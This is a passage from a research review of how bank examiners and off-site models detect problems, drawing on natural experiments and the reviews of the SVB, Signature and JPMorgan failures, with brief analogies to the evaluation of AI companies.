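Correia and colleagues tracked banks' revisions to their reported income or equity month by month from 2007 to 2023. They estimated how the chance of a revision changed in the six months before and after an examination began. The chance rose slightly in the two months before, probably because banks know that examiners are coming and start correcting their accounts. It jumped in the month of the examination and just after, then returned to normal within about six months.

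Banks close to failure made the most corrections. In the quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failing had a 30 percent chance of revising its equity down and a 3 percent chance of revising it up. Banks that survived had a 3 percent chance of revising down and a 1 percent chance of revising up.

In the five years before failure, a typical failing bank's equity fell by about 9 percentage points as a share of assets. About 4 of those points appeared only when the bank revised its original reports, so anyone relying on the originals would have missed almost half of the decline. Such omissions affect supervisors' legal powers as well as forecasts, because supervisors can use some of their strongest powers only when a bank's reported capital falls below set levels.

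Examiners are not responsible for all of those 4 points. Auditors and routine data checks also lead to revisions, and a bank that had already decided to correct its accounts might wait until the examination to do so. Correia and colleagues tested for this using banks that state and federal examiners take turns visiting. These banks know in advance who is coming, and the order has nothing to do with their condition. They made more revisions after examinations by federal examiners, who are generally stricter, so at least some corrections must result from what examiners do. The comparison does not show whether examiners uncover losses that the bank would never have reported or only make it report them sooner. Even earlier reporting would help a supervisor trying to act before a bank fails.

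Costello, Granja and Weber (2019), in *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, found that strict regulators are more likely to make banks restate their Call Reports. The effect was strongest before economic downturns and at banks with riskier assets. The study covered US commercial banks from 2001 through 2010 and focused on errors that had inflated reported capital, according to Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?* In Italy, banks reclassified more loans as bad after unannounced inspections.

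These corrections complicate any test of an off-site model, because the final version of old accounts includes figures that supervisors did not have at the time. In separate work, Gunther and Moore found that examiners' ratings match the revised accounts much better than the original ones. A model that performs well on revised data may therefore perform noticeably worse on newly filed reports.

### Whether investors learn anything new

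If examiners only confirm what outsiders already know, an examination should not affect a bank's share price. Berger and Davies (1994), in *The Information Content of Bank Examinations*, tested this with institutions whose shares traded actively on major exchanges between 1985 and 1989. They estimated each share's expected return from the movement of the wider market, then added up the differences between actual and expected returns before and after an examination.

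The version published in 1998, also titled *The Information Content of Bank Examinations*, distinguishes three things investors might learn: that the bank's books are honest, that regulators will treat the bank differently, and that its condition is better or worse than they thought. Berger and Davies estimated the effect of each by comparing returns around examinations that raised the bank's rating, lowered it or left it unchanged.

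In Berger and Davies's study, the only consistently strong effect was that downgrades appeared to reveal bad news about the bank's condition. They estimated that the value of having the books checked was close to zero or perhaps negative, and found only a small effect from changes in how regulators treat a bank.

Ratings are confidential, so investors could not have been reacting to a published downgrade. Berger and Davies found signs that some of the news reached investors through the bank's quarterly accounts. This fits the research on revisions, in which examiners find a loss and the bank then has to report it.

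Their result also partly answers Tomy's question of whether examinations reveal anything not already public. Analysts and investors were watching these actively traded institutions, yet examiners still found bad news that the share price did not reflect. Fewer outsiders watch smaller private banks, so examiners probably have more to discover there, though share prices can't be used to test this. The evidence covers only five years in the 1980s, and investors now have more data and better tools.

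### Which problems each method finds

Examiners have the advantage when finding a problem requires reading files or judging people:

- **Hidden loan losses.** The evidence for these is the strongest, because corrected accounts show the amounts. It covers well-rated banks as well as failing ones.
- **Weak controls.** The examination procedures that Gunther and Moore describe include checks on how a bank sets its reserves and whether it monitors its risks effectively. Revisions capture only the weaknesses that changed a reported figure, so they do not show how often examiners find the others.
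- **Poor management.** The evidence that examiners judge it well is indirect, and comes mostly from ratings that depart from a model's prediction.

Off-site models do as well or better when the problem already appears in the reported figures:

- **Overdue loans.** Banks have less room for judgment in reporting these than in estimating losses. Among banks within a year of failure, Correia and colleagues found that revisions to bad loans went up almost as often as down.
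- **Falling income and capital between visits.** A model can pick these up from each new Call Report, but only as accurately as the bank has estimated its losses.
- **Fast loan growth and expensive funding.** Measures that include these beat examiners' ratings in forecasts four to five years ahead.

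## Natural experiments: what changes when inspection is added, removed or made stricter

Examiners find losses that banks have left out of their reports, but a finding is useful only if the bank or its supervisor acts on it. Studies close to controlled experiments show that, after an inspection, banks admit to more bad loans and lend less to failing borrowers. Institutions take more risk when they lose their examiners. Supervisors who work from reported data can also change what banks do, though the evidence for this is weaker.

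Examiners visit weak banks more often, so a simple comparison of examined and unexamined banks would not show the effects of examination. It could make examinations appear to cause failures. It could also hide a benefit, because a very weak bank that examiners have helped become fairly weak still looks worse than a sound bank that nobody visited.

Choosing banks by lottery would solve this. Economists look instead for cases in which something unrelated to a bank's health, such as a staff shortage or a rota, decides which banks examiners visit. They call these natural experiments, and they usually compare changes:

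effect = (change at inspected banks) − (change at comparison banks)

If bad loans rise by 5 percent at inspected banks and by 2 percent at the others, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. The estimate is right only if bad loans would have changed by the same percentage in both groups without the inspection, so its accuracy depends heavily on how supervisors chose which banks to inspect.

### What a surprise inspection adds

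The Bank of Italy selects banks for inspection in a way that is close to random. Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2020), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, studied its inspections from 2010 to 2017 of mutual banks, which are small cooperative banks that lend mostly to local firms. Each year the Bank of Italy excludes the banks that pass its standard tests, about half of them. A confidential algorithm then ranks the rest using off-site data, the time since the last inspection, and the bank's organisation and location. Inspectors work down the ranking as far as staffing in each part of the country allows. In an average year they inspected 77 of the 143 eligible banks, and the economists used the other 66 for comparison.

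The banks do not know they are on the list, or when inspectors will come. A team of about five people spends an average of 66 days on the inspection. They can read loan applications, approval documents and emails between the bank and its borrowers, none of which are in the reports that Italian banks must file every month.

After an inspection, a bank's stock of bad loans rose by about 3 percent compared with banks that had not been inspected, and the increase came in the first quarter. Passalacqua and colleagues give 3.6 percent in one place and 3.1 percent in another. The lower figure matches their euro amounts, which show an increase of €1.19 million on an average stock of €38.28 million. They also report an effect of 12 percent of the average stock, but that figure adds up the same increase over four quarters, so it counts a reclassified loan again in each quarter that it remains bad.

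The 3 percent increase is modest, but it measures what a visit added to the reported data, because both groups of banks filed the same monthly reports and had the same off-site monitoring.

Total loans at inspected banks also fell by about 2.5 percent and took around seven quarters to recover. The whole cut was in lending to failing firms, which Passalacqua and colleagues defined as those whose loans an inspected bank had reclassified as bad within a quarter of the inspection. A bank would be expected to lend less to a firm after writing down its loan, but the inspected banks also moved credit towards healthy firms and new borrowers. Board members were more likely to leave after an inspection, and banks hired more staff for their control units. Inspectors therefore seem to have changed how these banks were run, as well as how they classified particular loans.

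The selection was not perfectly random. Supervisors add about seven banks a year on their own judgment, for instance after a whistleblower's tip, and inspected banks differed somewhat from the others in profitability. To check whether this mattered, the economists compared inspected banks only with one another, using the month inspectors happened to arrive. They still found more bad loans and less lending. The results are therefore fairly convincing for small local lenders but may not apply to a large bank with many lines of business.

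### Whether banks change only what inspectors look at

To avoid recording a loss, a bank may keep lending to a firm that cannot repay, a practice economists call zombie lending. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, 2023) tested whether inspections reduce it in Portugal, where supervisors inspected the eight largest banking groups during the country's financial rescue. In 2012 the inspectors reviewed loans to construction and real estate firms and to some closely connected businesses. In 2013 they reviewed loans to companies in all industries. The work took 58 central bank employees and 289 outside auditors a total of 153,000 hours.

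The inspectors checked a sample of each bank's loans, estimated how much the bank had understated its losses, and made it set aside more money. They did not tell the banks to stop lending to anyone. After the 2012 inspection, the eight groups had to add €861 million to their reserves, about 2.2 percent of the loans that inspectors had assessed.

Supervisors chose these banks for their size, so chance played no part. Bonfim and colleagues dealt with this by making three comparisons at once. They compared lending to the same firm by inspected and uninspected banks, lending by the same bank to failing and healthy firms, and lending between the same bank and firm before and after the inspection. Their regression has this form:

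new loan = firm-by-quarter effect + bank-by-quarter effect + firm-by-bank effect + β × (inspected × failing × after) + error

The first effect controls for changes in how much a firm wants to borrow, the second for changes in how much a bank lends overall, and the third for anything fixed about their relationship. The coefficient β then measures the extra change in an inspected bank's chance of giving new credit to a failing firm, which the economists defined as one whose debts exceed its assets.

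After the 2013 inspection, that chance was 3.7 percentage points lower in any given quarter. Banks gave new credit to about 18 percent of their existing borrowers in an average quarter, so this is the fall of about 20 percent that Bonfim and colleagues report. The fall was nearly 5 points when they compared only the four smallest inspected banks with the four largest uninspected ones, which suggests that bank size does not explain the result.

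They then used the narrower 2012 inspection to test whether banks had become more careful in general. In construction and real estate, inspected banks became 4.4 points less likely to give a failing firm new credit. They found no significant change in new credit to failing hotels and restaurants, which they treated as uninspected. They concluded that banks stopped supporting failing firms because inspectors had already made them recognise the losses, and that fear of future inspections had little effect.

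This is good evidence that inspection changes behaviour mainly where inspectors look, but it doesn't show that nothing changed elsewhere. Judging by its t-statistic, the estimate for hotels and restaurants is too imprecise to distinguish a fall of two points from no fall. The 2012 inspection also covered some tourism firms, so hotels were not completely uninspected. But that should have made an effect there easier to find, so it doesn't explain why the economists found none.

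If AI companies respond the same way, an evaluator who tests a model only for hacking ability should not expect the company to become more careful about other risks.

A narrow inspection can also move a problem to another bank. After the 2012 inspection, uninspected banks seem to have taken on some of the failing construction and real estate firms that inspected banks had dropped. The economists saw no sign of this after the broader 2013 inspection.

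In 2013 the banks began to cut credit to failing firms soon after the inspection started, before the inspectors had reached their conclusions. Bonfim and colleagues suggest that the banks already knew they had overstated the quality of their loans, so the inspectors may have had their effect more by removing a reason to hide losses than by discovering anything new. Earlier research they cite found that higher capital requirements alone had failed to reduce zombie lending in Portugal, because the requirements gave banks even more reason to avoid admitting losses.

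### What happens when examiners leave

The opposite experiment took place in the United States in 1983, when the office that supervised savings and loans in one region moved to Dallas and most of its staff did not go with it. Savings and loans are institutions that take deposits and traditionally use them for home loans. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision department left, and most of those who stayed were junior administrators. Two field agents remained to monitor almost 500 institutions across 550,000 square miles.

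Kandrac and Schlusche used the move to measure what happens when oversight falls for reasons unrelated to the institutions' condition (*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, 2021). The office had trouble replacing experienced staff. In 1984, trainees made up 43 percent of examiners in the Dallas district, compared with 22 percent across all districts, according to slides by Kandrac and Schlusche.

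The affected institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital than institutions elsewhere under the same rules. They were also more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent institutions.

In 1986 the national regulator sent 250 supervisors and examiners from other parts of the country to examine institutions in the region. Kandrac and Schlusche found that the additional risk-taking then stopped. Unusually reckless local managers are therefore a less likely explanation for the results, because they would have had to become cautious just as the examiners arrived. A regional downturn is a more serious alternative, since oil prices collapsed that year and Texas depended heavily on oil. But Kandrac and Schlusche found none of the same patterns at otherwise similar institutions that had a different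 supervisor.

The move shows what happens when an agency loses nearly all its supervisors in a region. It cannot show how much of the harm came from missing visits and how much from reports that nobody had time to read. It also offers little evidence about smaller changes, such as Congress's recent decision to let more US banks go 18 months between examinations. Rezende and Wu's 2014 study is more relevant to those changes. Passalacqua and colleagues note that it uses sharp changes in how often supervisors examine banks. In their review *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025) include it among studies that generally suggest supervision reduces risk-taking.

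### When the rota brings a stricter examiner

Inspectors' strictness can matter as well as their presence. Federal examiners tend to give worse ratings than state examiners to banks in the same condition. The two take turns examining some banks. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, some of these banks were due for a federal examination and others for a state one.

Correia and colleagues used this to study about 3,600 banks. All of them had been healthy enough before the crisis to qualify for alternating examinations. The economists counted a bank as having strict supervision if federal examiners led at least one of its examinations in the 18 months after Lehman failed. Federal examiners might have gone out of their way to visit the weaker banks, so the economists estimated the effect in two steps:

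strict supervision = a + b × (federal turn due) + controls + error

outcome = c + β × (strict supervision, as predicted by the first step) + controls + error

The second step uses only the differences in strictness that come from the rota. The table gives the main results up to the end of 2013.

| Outcome | Effect of strict supervision | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| CAMELS rating | 0.22 of a grade worse | 2.05 |
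| Chance of a public enforcement action | +5.7 points | 18% |
| Chance of failure | +3.2 points | 3.4% |
| Time from Lehman's failure to the bank's own, if it failed | 432 days shorter | 962 days |
| Deposit insurer's loss, as a share of a failed bank's assets | −9.2 points | 22% |
| Growth in total loans | −5.8 points | 14% |

These estimates combine the effect of the first strict examination with the effects of everything it led to, so they don't isolate the effect of a single tough examiner. Banks that got into trouble with federal examiners early in the crisis were examined more often afterwards, with about one extra examination for every two banks, and their examinations lasted about four days longer on average. The estimates also don't measure the effect of being examined rather than not, because banks in both groups had examinations.

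The increase in failures is nearly as large as the average failure rate, but it does not mean that federal examiners ruined sound banks. Strictly supervised banks reported slightly less capital, but they had also recognised more losses and paid less to shareholders. The reduction in dividends equalled 1.4 percent of their pre-crisis assets, so their true capital was probably higher than it would have been under lenient examiners. Correia and colleagues conclude that some banks weak enough to close under one set of supervisory standards stayed open under another. The effect on failures was about twice as large at banks in areas where house prices had done worst, at 4.3 percentage points compared with 2.1.

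The choice of examiner affected both a bank's rating and its chance of closure, which also confirms that failures are not an independent test of examiners' ratings.

### What strictness saves and what it costs

Correia and colleagues found that when a bank failed, strict supervision reduced the insurer's loss by about 9 cents for each dollar of the bank's assets. The average loss was 22 cents, so this is a reduction of roughly two-fifths. They describe the losses as around 9 percent lower, but their regression shows that they mean percentage points.

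The estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 116 failures. It is statistically significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent level, and the 95 percent range runs from a saving of about 19 cents to no saving. The estimate for the speed of closure, based on the same 116 banks, is a little more certain.

The lower loss rate also applies only to banks that failed, and strict supervision made more banks fail, so the results do not establish that it reduced the insurer's total losses during the crisis. Suppose there are 1,000 banks with $100 million in assets each. If 20 fail under lenient examiners and the insurer loses 27 cents per dollar of their assets, it loses $540 million. If 52 fail under strict examiners and the insurer loses 18 cents per dollar, it loses $936 million. These figures are only an illustration, and the real total also depends on whether the weak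 banks that lenient examiners left open recovered or failed later.

Each failure may have cost less for several reasons. Closing a bank sooner gives its managers less time to make desperate bets, but Correia and colleagues estimate that speed explains at most about a third of the saving. Lower dividends left more money in the bank. Strict examiners probably also closed some less troubled banks, which would have been cheaper to close anyway. Early closure also had a disadvantage, because failed banks attracted far fewer bidders in 2009–2011 than in 2012–2014.

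Strict supervision left borrowers with less credit. By the end of 2013, loans at strictly supervised banks had grown by 5.8 points less than at other banks. The strictly supervised banks also had about 3 percent fewer branches and 2 percent fewer employees than they would otherwise have had. Some of the loans they didn't make would have gone to firms that could not repay them, as in Portugal. But the banks also cut back on business loans, which had defaulted less often than property loans, so some sound borrowers probably lost credit during a recession.

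The gap in lending had almost disappeared by the end of 2018, at least among the banks that were still operating. The fall in lending was also temporary in Italy. A strict examination therefore seems to reduce lending mainly in the first few years, which is a serious drawback in a crisis, when firms most need credit. Correia and colleagues do not claim to know whether US supervision is too strict or too lenient overall.

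### Scrutiny without a visit

Supervisors in Brazil use off-site models to plan examinations, but they also contact banks directly when something in the reported data looks wrong. The models can therefore have an effect separate from that of examinations.

The Central Bank of Brazil has run an automated monitoring system since the end of 2010. It compares a lender's latest figures with its past figures and with those of similar lenders, and checks whether the figures agree with one another. For example, the deposits reported for a bank's branches should add up to the total the parent bank reports. When the system produces an alert, an analyst looks into it and passes it to a supervisory team. The team may email the lender or, in a more serious case, visit it. The central bank does not announce these contacts, impose penalties through them or require the lender to raise capital. Half of the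 cases took no more than 25 days to resolve.

Degryse and colleagues studied 1,285 lenders, 204 of which had at least one such contact between 2010 and 2022. In the two years after the contact, these lenders reported about 20 percent more problem loans than would otherwise have been expected, and their provisions for losses rose by a similar amount. They reduced credit by about 5 percent to borrowers who were behind on payments, compared with their other borrowers, and charged them higher interest. Their capital and total lending did not change significantly.

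The 20 percent increase in Brazil is not comparable with the 3 percent increase after Italian inspections, because the banks were selected differently. The Italian banks were a nearly random selection from those eligible. The Brazilian lenders had attracted attention because their figures looked odd, and they were also larger and less profitable than the others, with less capital. A lender whose loans were about to go bad might well have triggered an alert first, and its problem loans would then have risen even without any contact.

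Degryse and colleagues found no difference in trends before the alerts and got similar results when they compared each lender with others like it. Their most persuasive evidence comes from firms that borrowed from several lenders. After a contact, the affected lender lowered its credit ratings for its riskiest borrowers, which brought them closer to the ratings that other lenders gave the same firms. This suggests that the lender had been too optimistic, and a sudden decline in the borrowers would not easily explain the change.

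The Brazilian results suggest that banks also improve things supervisors don't examine. Very few of the contacts concerned a lender's loans, yet lenders changed their reporting on loans, and the result held when the economists excluded those few contacts. Other lenders based in the same municipality also changed their reporting. Degryse and colleagues think that a contact changes what banks believe the supervisor knows and can find out. The effect was stronger at lenders far from the supervisor's offices, perhaps because they had previously felt safer.

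The difference may come from how much banks knew about the supervisor's plans. Portuguese banks could see that the 2012 inspectors wanted files on construction and real estate, but a Brazilian bank that receives an unexpected question about its deposits cannot tell what else the supervisor has noticed. If so, banks will limit their improvements to the inspected area mainly when they know what the inspection covers.

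Some of the Brazilian alerts led to visits, so they do not test off-site supervision alone. Bisetti, cited by Degryse and colleagues, comes closer by using a size threshold that changed how much US banks had to report. When the Federal Reserve reduced its off-site surveillance, shareholders lost value, and managers did more to make earnings look better than they were. Visits to these banks had not stopped, so the reports themselves seem to have restrained managers to some extent.

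Visits may still have longer-lasting effects. Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis, in *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks’ commercial real estate risk*, compared two kinds of review that European supervisors carried out at large banks in 2021 and 2022. Supervisors inspected 22 banks on-site and reviewed another 15 from their desks. A further 44 banks had neither. The economists measured each bank's coverage ratio:

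coverage ratio = money set aside for losses on commercial property loans ÷ commercial property loans in trouble

After on-site inspections, this ratio rose by about 12 percentage points on average compared with the 44 other banks. The increase lasted for at least two years and was larger in the second year than in the first. After desk reviews, the ratio was about 9 points higher in the first quarter and 12 points higher in the second, but the increase then faded. Averaged over the whole period, the effect of desk reviews was too small to distinguish from zero.

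Supervisors chose these banks because of their risks, and Jo and colleagues describe the results as associations that may not be causal. Inspected banks also received more demands, with an average of 13.5 instructions or recommendations each, and supervisors classed 60 percent of these as high or very high in severity. Banks that had desk reviews received about five, of which 28 percent were that severe. The lasting effect of inspections may therefore come from the tougher demands that followed rather than from the visit itself. Jo and colleagues could not separate the two because they had no group of desk reviews that ended in equally tough demands.

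## Failure reviews: what examiners missed or left unresolved

After a costly bank failure, US law requires an inspector general to review what the bank's supervisors did. These reviews show how a team with full access to a bank can still fail to keep it out of trouble. Examiners have to see a problem, judge it serious and make the bank fix it. In the cases below, they usually saw at least part of the problem but rated it too mildly or waited too long to act.

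### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors, and it quadrupled in size in a few years. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) reports that 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, compared with about 45 percent across the industry. Uninsured depositors have good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

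The bank had put much of this money into long-term government-backed bonds. Their average duration, a measure of how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates, was 6.2 years:

percentage change in price ≈ −duration × change in interest rate in percentage points

A two-point rise in interest rates would therefore cut the value of these bonds by about 12 percent. Under the rules for banks of its size, SVB did not have to deduct such losses from its regulatory capital unless it sold the bonds. At the end of 2022 it reported $15 billion of equity, but at market prices its equity was about minus $3 billion. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after.

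Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision. It concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had done too little about the ones they found. The table, based on the review's chapter *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, follows three risks through the steps.

| Risk | What examiners saw | How they graded it | What they did about it |
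|---|---|---|---|
| Management and governance | Weak risk management, in letters from 2019 onwards | 2 until August 2022, then 3 | Three urgent findings in May 2022; an enforcement agreement still in draft at failure |
| Running out of cash | Poor planning and stress tests, in late 2021 | 1 until August 2022, then 2 | Six findings in November 2021, all open at failure |
| Rising interest rates | Breaches of the bank's own limits, in 2020, 2021 and 2022 | 2; a cut to 3 planned but never issued | One finding in November 2022; a full examination postponed to late 2023 |

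Examiners came closest to missing the problem altogether on interest rates. For years one person had reviewed the bank's interest-rate risk and its investments in two or three weeks, sometimes along with its cash position and its models. These reviews still turned up breaches of a limit on the bank's economic value of equity:

economic value of equity = present value of assets − present value of liabilities

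The bank tests how far this figure would fall if rates rose. In April 2022 SVB temporarily stopped breaching the limit by assuming that its deposits would stay longer, without selling any bonds. It had also begun removing its hedges against rising rates. Supervisors knew in January that the change in assumptions was coming but recorded no concern at the time. The Federal Reserve now considers the change poorly supported.

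The bank did much the same with its cash. By the end of August 2022, its internal stress test showed it would be about $18 billion short after 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In October it changed its assumptions again, which reduced the cash it appeared to need by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about this too and planned to check it in a 2023 review. They had criticised how the bank managed its cash but still thought it had enough.

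### Nine months to a downgrade

Supervisors were slow to take each further step. In 2021 SVB outgrew the Federal Reserve's programme for regional banks, and a larger, more specialised team took over. That August the team began its first examination of the bank's cash planning, which led to the six findings. SVB had held the best possible liquidity grade since at least 2017. By November the team was considering a downgrade for governance as well. But the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory as recently as May, and the supervisors decided they did not yet have enough evidence to reverse that rating.

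So supervisors postponed the rating and carried out another examination. On August 17, 2022, they downgraded SVB's composite rating from 2 to 3. SVB was therefore one of the few failed banks to hold a 2 at any point in their final year, although it no longer had that rating when it failed. The downgrade would normally have led to a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement on what the bank must fix. Almost seven months later, Federal Reserve offices and California's state regulator were still drafting it.

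The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, according to the Federal Reserve. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* notes that this was about three times as many as similar banks had. About half concerned computer systems, data security and outside suppliers. Six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. A long list of findings can make supervision look strict even when only one of them addresses the bank's largest risk.

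Large banks used the case to argue that examiners spend too much time on the wrong things. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), a representative of their trade association compared such examinations to management consulting and said examiners should focus on the core risks to a bank's finances. The list of findings partly supports this argument, but weak management was also a cause of the failure. The bank had no chief risk officer for most of 2022, and supervisors chose not to cite this as a violation because the bank was looking for one.

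Supervisors were slow to act on Silicon Valley Bank. One explanation, which staff gave the Federal Reserve's review team, is that policymakers had wanted them to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before criticising one. No written policy required this. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on bankregblog, highlights a passage in the review about supervisors feeling that they needed "ironclad assessments". Michael Barr, who led the review, took charge of supervision only in July 2022, so this explanation puts much of the blame on a predecessor's policies. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) gives a less political explanation, that supervision did not adapt as the bank grew and became more complex.

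SVB's failure does not settle whether on-site or off-site supervision works better, because both had produced warnings three months before the bank failed. Tarullo reports that a model used by Federal Reserve staff in Washington had flagged a possible problem with the bank's liquidity, and that nobody followed it up, for reasons the public record does not explain. On December 1, 2022, the team supervising the bank sent senior officials a memo warning that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession. The memo noted that clients had already withdrawn $49 billion that year and that the bank's bonds had lost value.

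### The same risk at other banks

One failure cannot show whether examiners across the country were missing the same thing. In *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*, Gopalan and Granja (2023) investigated this using confidential ratings of US banks from before and during the rise in interest rates. They sorted banks by asset duration and compared how often examiners lowered their grades for sensitivity to market risk.

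| Exposure to rising rates | Share downgraded before the second quarter of 2022 | Share downgraded afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth of banks | 6% | 16% |
| Least exposed fifth of banks | 6% | 8% |

The rate of downgrades rose by about eight percentage points more at the most exposed banks. A general decline in banks' health does not explain this well, because exposed banks were no more likely to get worse grades for capital, loans, management or earnings. Examiners did not seek out the exposed banks either. Most examinations follow a fixed timetable, and the banks examined before interest rates rose looked similar to those examined after. Examiners were also less likely to downgrade banks that made heavy use of derivatives, which can protect against rising interest rates.

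Examiners generally did see the interest-rate risk, but only after the Federal Reserve had started raising rates and markets had reacted. The downgrades were also limited. Exposure to rising rates had no significant effect on a bank's composite rating, which has more consequences than a single grade, and most of the exposed banks kept their market-risk grade too. Examiners were not necessarily wrong about all of these banks, since some had hedges or reliable depositors.

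Examiners did not respond clearly to the other half of SVB's problem, its reliance on uninsured deposits. Banks that relied heavily on these deposits were not significantly more likely to get a worse grade for liquidity or market risk in 2021 or 2022. Examiners also reacted to losses on bonds that a bank might sell, which appear on its balance sheet, but not to losses on bonds it said it would hold until they matured. That changed in the first quarter of 2023, when SVB failed. Examiners across the system therefore made some of the same mistakes as those at SVB, and a better team in San Francisco might have made some of them too.

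After a downgrade, banks tended to hold fewer long-term bonds and more cash. Gopalan and Granja take this as a sign that supervisors made the system safer and possibly prevented some failures. They caution that the most exposed banks might have cut back anyway, and that their data end soon after many of the downgrades. The finding fits better-controlled evidence from Italy and Portugal that banks change their behaviour after an inspection, but it is weak evidence on its own.

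### Signature Bank

Signature Bank, in New York, failed two days after SVB. It had also grown very quickly, and about 90 percent of its deposits were uninsured, some of them from cryptocurrency businesses. In its review, the FDIC (2023) blamed poor management and estimated the cost to the deposit insurance fund at about $2.5 billion.

Here examiners saw the main risk, the bank's dependence on uninsured deposits, and had reported it every year since at least 2017. In 2019 they lowered the bank's liquidity grade to 3 and told its board to improve its plan for a sudden loss of funding. That instruction was still unresolved when the bank failed. On its last weekend, the bank faced $7.9 billion of withdrawals due on Monday and had at most $3 billion to pay them.

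Examiners' main mistake at Signature was rating its managers too highly. The bank had a composite rating of 2 and a management grade of 2 until the day before it closed, when the FDIC cut both to 5. The examiners' reports called management's performance satisfactory but also described recommendations the managers had left unresolved for years. The FDIC concluded that it should have lowered the management grade to 3 as early as the second half of 2021. That would probably have lowered the composite rating too and made enforcement possible.

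The liquidity grade was harder to get right. At the end of 2021 the bank held almost $30 billion in cash, so a 4 would have been difficult to defend, however bad its planning. A year later the cash was down to $6 billion. The FDIC didn't issue its examination report for 2021 until December 2022, when its description of the bank was largely out of date.

Such delays were common at Signature. Of 36 letters reporting review results, 24 reached the bank at least 100 days after examiners had discussed the findings with its managers, according to the House Financial Services Committee (2023). The letters should generally take 50 to 60 days.

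Unfilled posts were a large part of the reason. Since 2020, an average of 40 percent of the 61 positions for large-bank examiners in the FDIC's New York region had been vacant or filled by temporary staff (The Star, *Signature Bank oversight hampered by lack of staff*, 2023). The agency twice advertised the job of leading the Signature team and found no qualified applicant (quoted in bankregblog, *SBNY's Data Issues*). The FDIC's explanations include New York's cost of living and better pay elsewhere. Its inspector general later recommended that it rethink how it attracts, keeps and allocates staff (FDIC OIG, *Material Loss Review Signature Bank New York*).

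Staff shortages explain the late letters and cancelled reviews better than they explain the management grade. The examiners already had years of unresolved findings and could have lowered the grade from 2 to 3 without further visits. They may have lacked the experience or confidence to do so, and the FDIC partly acknowledges this when it says the team's skills were inadequate.

### JPMorgan's losses in 2012

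JPMorgan Chase had plenty of examiners in 2012, with about 65 from the OCC working there full time. That year, traders in its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when borrowers default or look more likely to. Much of the trading took place in London.

US Senate investigators reported in 2013 that the bank had left data on this portfolio out of routine reports to the OCC and had not told the agency how fast it was growing. The examiners had not objected when reports were missing. But they did receive figures showing that the office had repeatedly exceeded its risk limits, and they did not look into them. They also did not question a new model, adopted by the bank in January 2012, that roughly halved the office's reported risk. SVB used its models in a similar way ten years later.

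The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised JPMorgan's holding company, had noticed the risk earlier. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found in 2014 that the New York Fed's staff had planned to examine the office but never did, and that they did not discuss their concerns with the OCC.

A resident team can ask for anything, but at a bank with thousands of traders, even 65 people will depend on the bank's own reports to decide what to ask for. JPMorgan was also large and profitable enough to absorb the loss, so the case is better evidence of whether examiners notice a problem than of whether they can save a bank.

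### The banks that did not fail

All of these cases became public because something went badly wrong. If an examiner persuaded a bank to sell its long-term bonds in 2021, nobody wrote a report about it. Reviews of failures therefore cannot be used to estimate what share of problems examiners catch. Nor can they be used to judge whether 31 open findings should have alarmed anyone, because that depends on how many banks have had as many and survived.

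Tarullo also objects that reviewers know the outcome, which can make a difficult but reasonable decision look foolish. His other objection is that an agency reviewing itself chooses what to publish, perhaps to protect some of its offices or blame others. The reviews of the 2023 failures contain very little about what supervisors said to one another, so it is often impossible to tell whether a junior examiner raised the right concern and a superior overruled it, or whether nobody raised it.

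Better training might help if nobody saw the problem, but it would do little for an examiner who saw it but whose boss overruled them.

### Whether examiners go soft

A common explanation for cases like these is capture, in which supervisors come to serve the interests of the companies they oversee, or to see things as those companies do. An examiner might hope for a job at the bank or come to like the bank employees who work nearby. Critics raise similar doubts about the independence of evaluators who work inside AI companies.

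The best-known evidence comes from a review the New York Fed requested in 2009. It asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed staff and described a culture in which people deferred to the banks, avoided speaking up and softened their views to reach agreement. The interviews covered one institution and took place after the crisis, so they cannot show how common the problem was or whether it changed any particular decision.

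Tarullo, who led the Federal Reserve's work on supervision as a governor until 2017, doubts that capture explains much. Banks have reason to hire rigorous examiners rather than lenient ones. A 2014 study by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi supports this, finding that banks hire supervisors mainly for their expertise when enforcement becomes tougher, and not as a reward for leniency. But this evidence about hiring does not rule out a subtler kind of capture, in which an examiner who sees the same managers every week starts to accept their explanations.

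The supervisors at SVB seem to have worried less about offending the bank than about being overruled by their own agency. Tarullo argues that this is typical, because an examiner whose superiors reject a recommendation loses standing with colleagues, and the bank may stop listening to the examiner. Tarullo has asked many supervisors about this over the years, and they generally answered that a future bank failure is unlikely, while the damage to their careers would be immediate. Tarullo admits that this evidence is unscientific.

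Agencies have tried several remedies for capture, and the evidence on them is thin:

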